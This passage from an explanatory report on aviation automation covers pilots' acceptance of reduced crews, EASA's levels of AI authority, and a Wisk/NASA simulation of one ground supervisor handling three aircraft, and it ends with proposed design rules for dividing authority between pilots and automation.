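*Pilot Acceptance of Reduced Crew Operations in Commercial Aviation* (Kranich, Sen and Pötters, 2026) reports an online survey of 125 active, former and trainee commercial pilots, 81% of whom rejected reduced crews. On a scale from 1 to 5, average acceptance was 2.12 for resting one pilot during cruise and 1.59 for flying with a single pilot throughout.

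Pilots who trusted automation more were more willing to accept reduced crews, but the link was moderate (r = .32), so trust would account for only about a tenth of the variation in acceptance. Many comments were about losing a colleague who could check decisions and help in an emergency. A pilot can have this concern and still trust the automation, so increasing trust would probably not persuade most pilots to accept reduced crews. Concern about job security was not significantly linked to acceptance, but it is hard to measure and pilots may not admit to it. The sample was self-selected and doesn't represent all pilots. Acceptance also doesn't show whether reduced crews would be safe.

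### Levels of authority for AI

In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA sorted AI systems by how much authority people keep, and it didn't base that authority on trust. At level 1, the AI supplies information or suggests decisions, and the human keeps full authority. At level 2A, it also carries out actions under the human's direction. At level 2B, it makes and carries out decisions under supervision, and the human keeps partial authority. At level 3A, the human has authority only to step in after an alert, and at level 3B nobody supervises the AI. The paper's detailed guidance covers only levels 1 and 2.

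Autoland follows fixed rules, so these levels fit it only by analogy. With an unconscious pilot it would resemble level 3B, and with two alert pilots supervising it would be closer to 2B. The software is identical in both cases, but the supervising pilots need far more information. A cockpit that detected an incapacitated pilot and took over would move from level 2 to level 3 in flight. Its designers would have to show that it was safe at both levels and during the change.

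Reliable Robotics is developing an autopilot for every phase of flight in the Cessna Caravan and plans for human supervision from the start. The Air Current reports that the company is designing the autopilot to meet the safety requirements for normal use in small aircraft and existing standards for automatic landing. Brandon Suarez, who leads the company's work on uncrewed aircraft, expects the pilot to stay responsible and accountable even after moving to the ground. He said the company is working out what information and control a person needs before they can fairly be held accountable.

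### One supervisor and three aircraft

A person on the ground may soon have to supervise several aircraft at once. Wisk Aero's *Wisk and NASA Simulate Multi-Aircraft Autonomous Flight Operations in Controlled Airspace* (2026) describes a test by the company, a Boeing subsidiary developing autonomous air taxis. One supervisor managed three simulated aircraft flying between two San Francisco Bay Area airports, among conventional traffic. The supervisors spoke to air traffic controllers, who used their existing tools and procedures. The scenarios included routine flights and emergencies.

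The researchers measured response times, delays, situational awareness and mental workload, but Wisk doesn't list trust among the measures. Wisk says the test proved the arrangement is feasible but gives no numerical results, so outsiders can't tell how close the supervisors came to being overloaded.

Wisk says that having one supervisor for every three aircraft is essential to affordable service, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Ryan (2026) adds in *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* that NASA sees remote supervision as a possible response to growing cargo demand, costs and a shortage of pilots. Daleo reports in *NASA, Boeing’s Wisk Aero Make Self-Flying Aircraft Breakthrough* that US rules currently restrict one person from flying several uncrewed aircraft. Wisk plans to test the arrangement in real flights.

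Average workload would not show whether one supervisor is enough, because the danger comes when two aircraft need help together. If each needs the supervisor's full attention for a share q of the time, independently of the others, the share of time when at least two need it is:

3q²(1 − q) + q³

If each of the three aircraft independently needs help 5% of the time, two or more need it at once 0.7% of the time. If each needs help 20% of the time, that rises to 10%. Real emergencies are often not independent, since fog at one airport or a fault in shared software could affect all three aircraft.

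A supervisor of three flights may have the authority to intervene in all of them but not the time. When two aircraft need help at once, one has to keep flying itself, whether or not the supervisor trusts it. Each aircraft therefore has to be safe without immediate help, a stricter requirement than Ribbit's software had to meet with a safety pilot beside the switch.

### Design rules

The evidence supports several rules for dividing authority. They are inferences from separate findings, and nobody has tested them together.

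- Set the automation's authority by how well it performs in the conditions at hand, and use trust to decide what the pilot needs to know. In the wet-runway example, a computer that followed trust would have made the pilot's mistake worse.
- Settle who will land while there is still time for a safe handover. The 12-second delay that Griffiths and colleagues found after full automation would outlast a landing flare.
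- Let pilots take back one task without losing the rest. The King Air crew apparently had to choose between keeping Autoland and talking to the tower.
- Before announcing that a pilot is incapacitated, check again, and let a pilot who is fit correct the message. Autoland had no message for a conscious crew who wanted it to continue.
- Tell supervising pilots what the automation can't do. The King Air's manual did not warn them that Autoland would not abandon a landing.
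- Give a pilot returning from rest time to wake up and a briefing before handing over control. If the aircraft can't remain safe for that long with one pilot, the other pilot shouldn't be asleep.
- After reducing the automation's authority, show pilots what it would have done. Gao and Lee's model predicts that trust otherwise recovers very slowly.
- Test a supervisor of several aircraft with simultaneous problems that have a common cause. A test with one emergency at a time would miss the situation in which the supervisor's authority is least useful.
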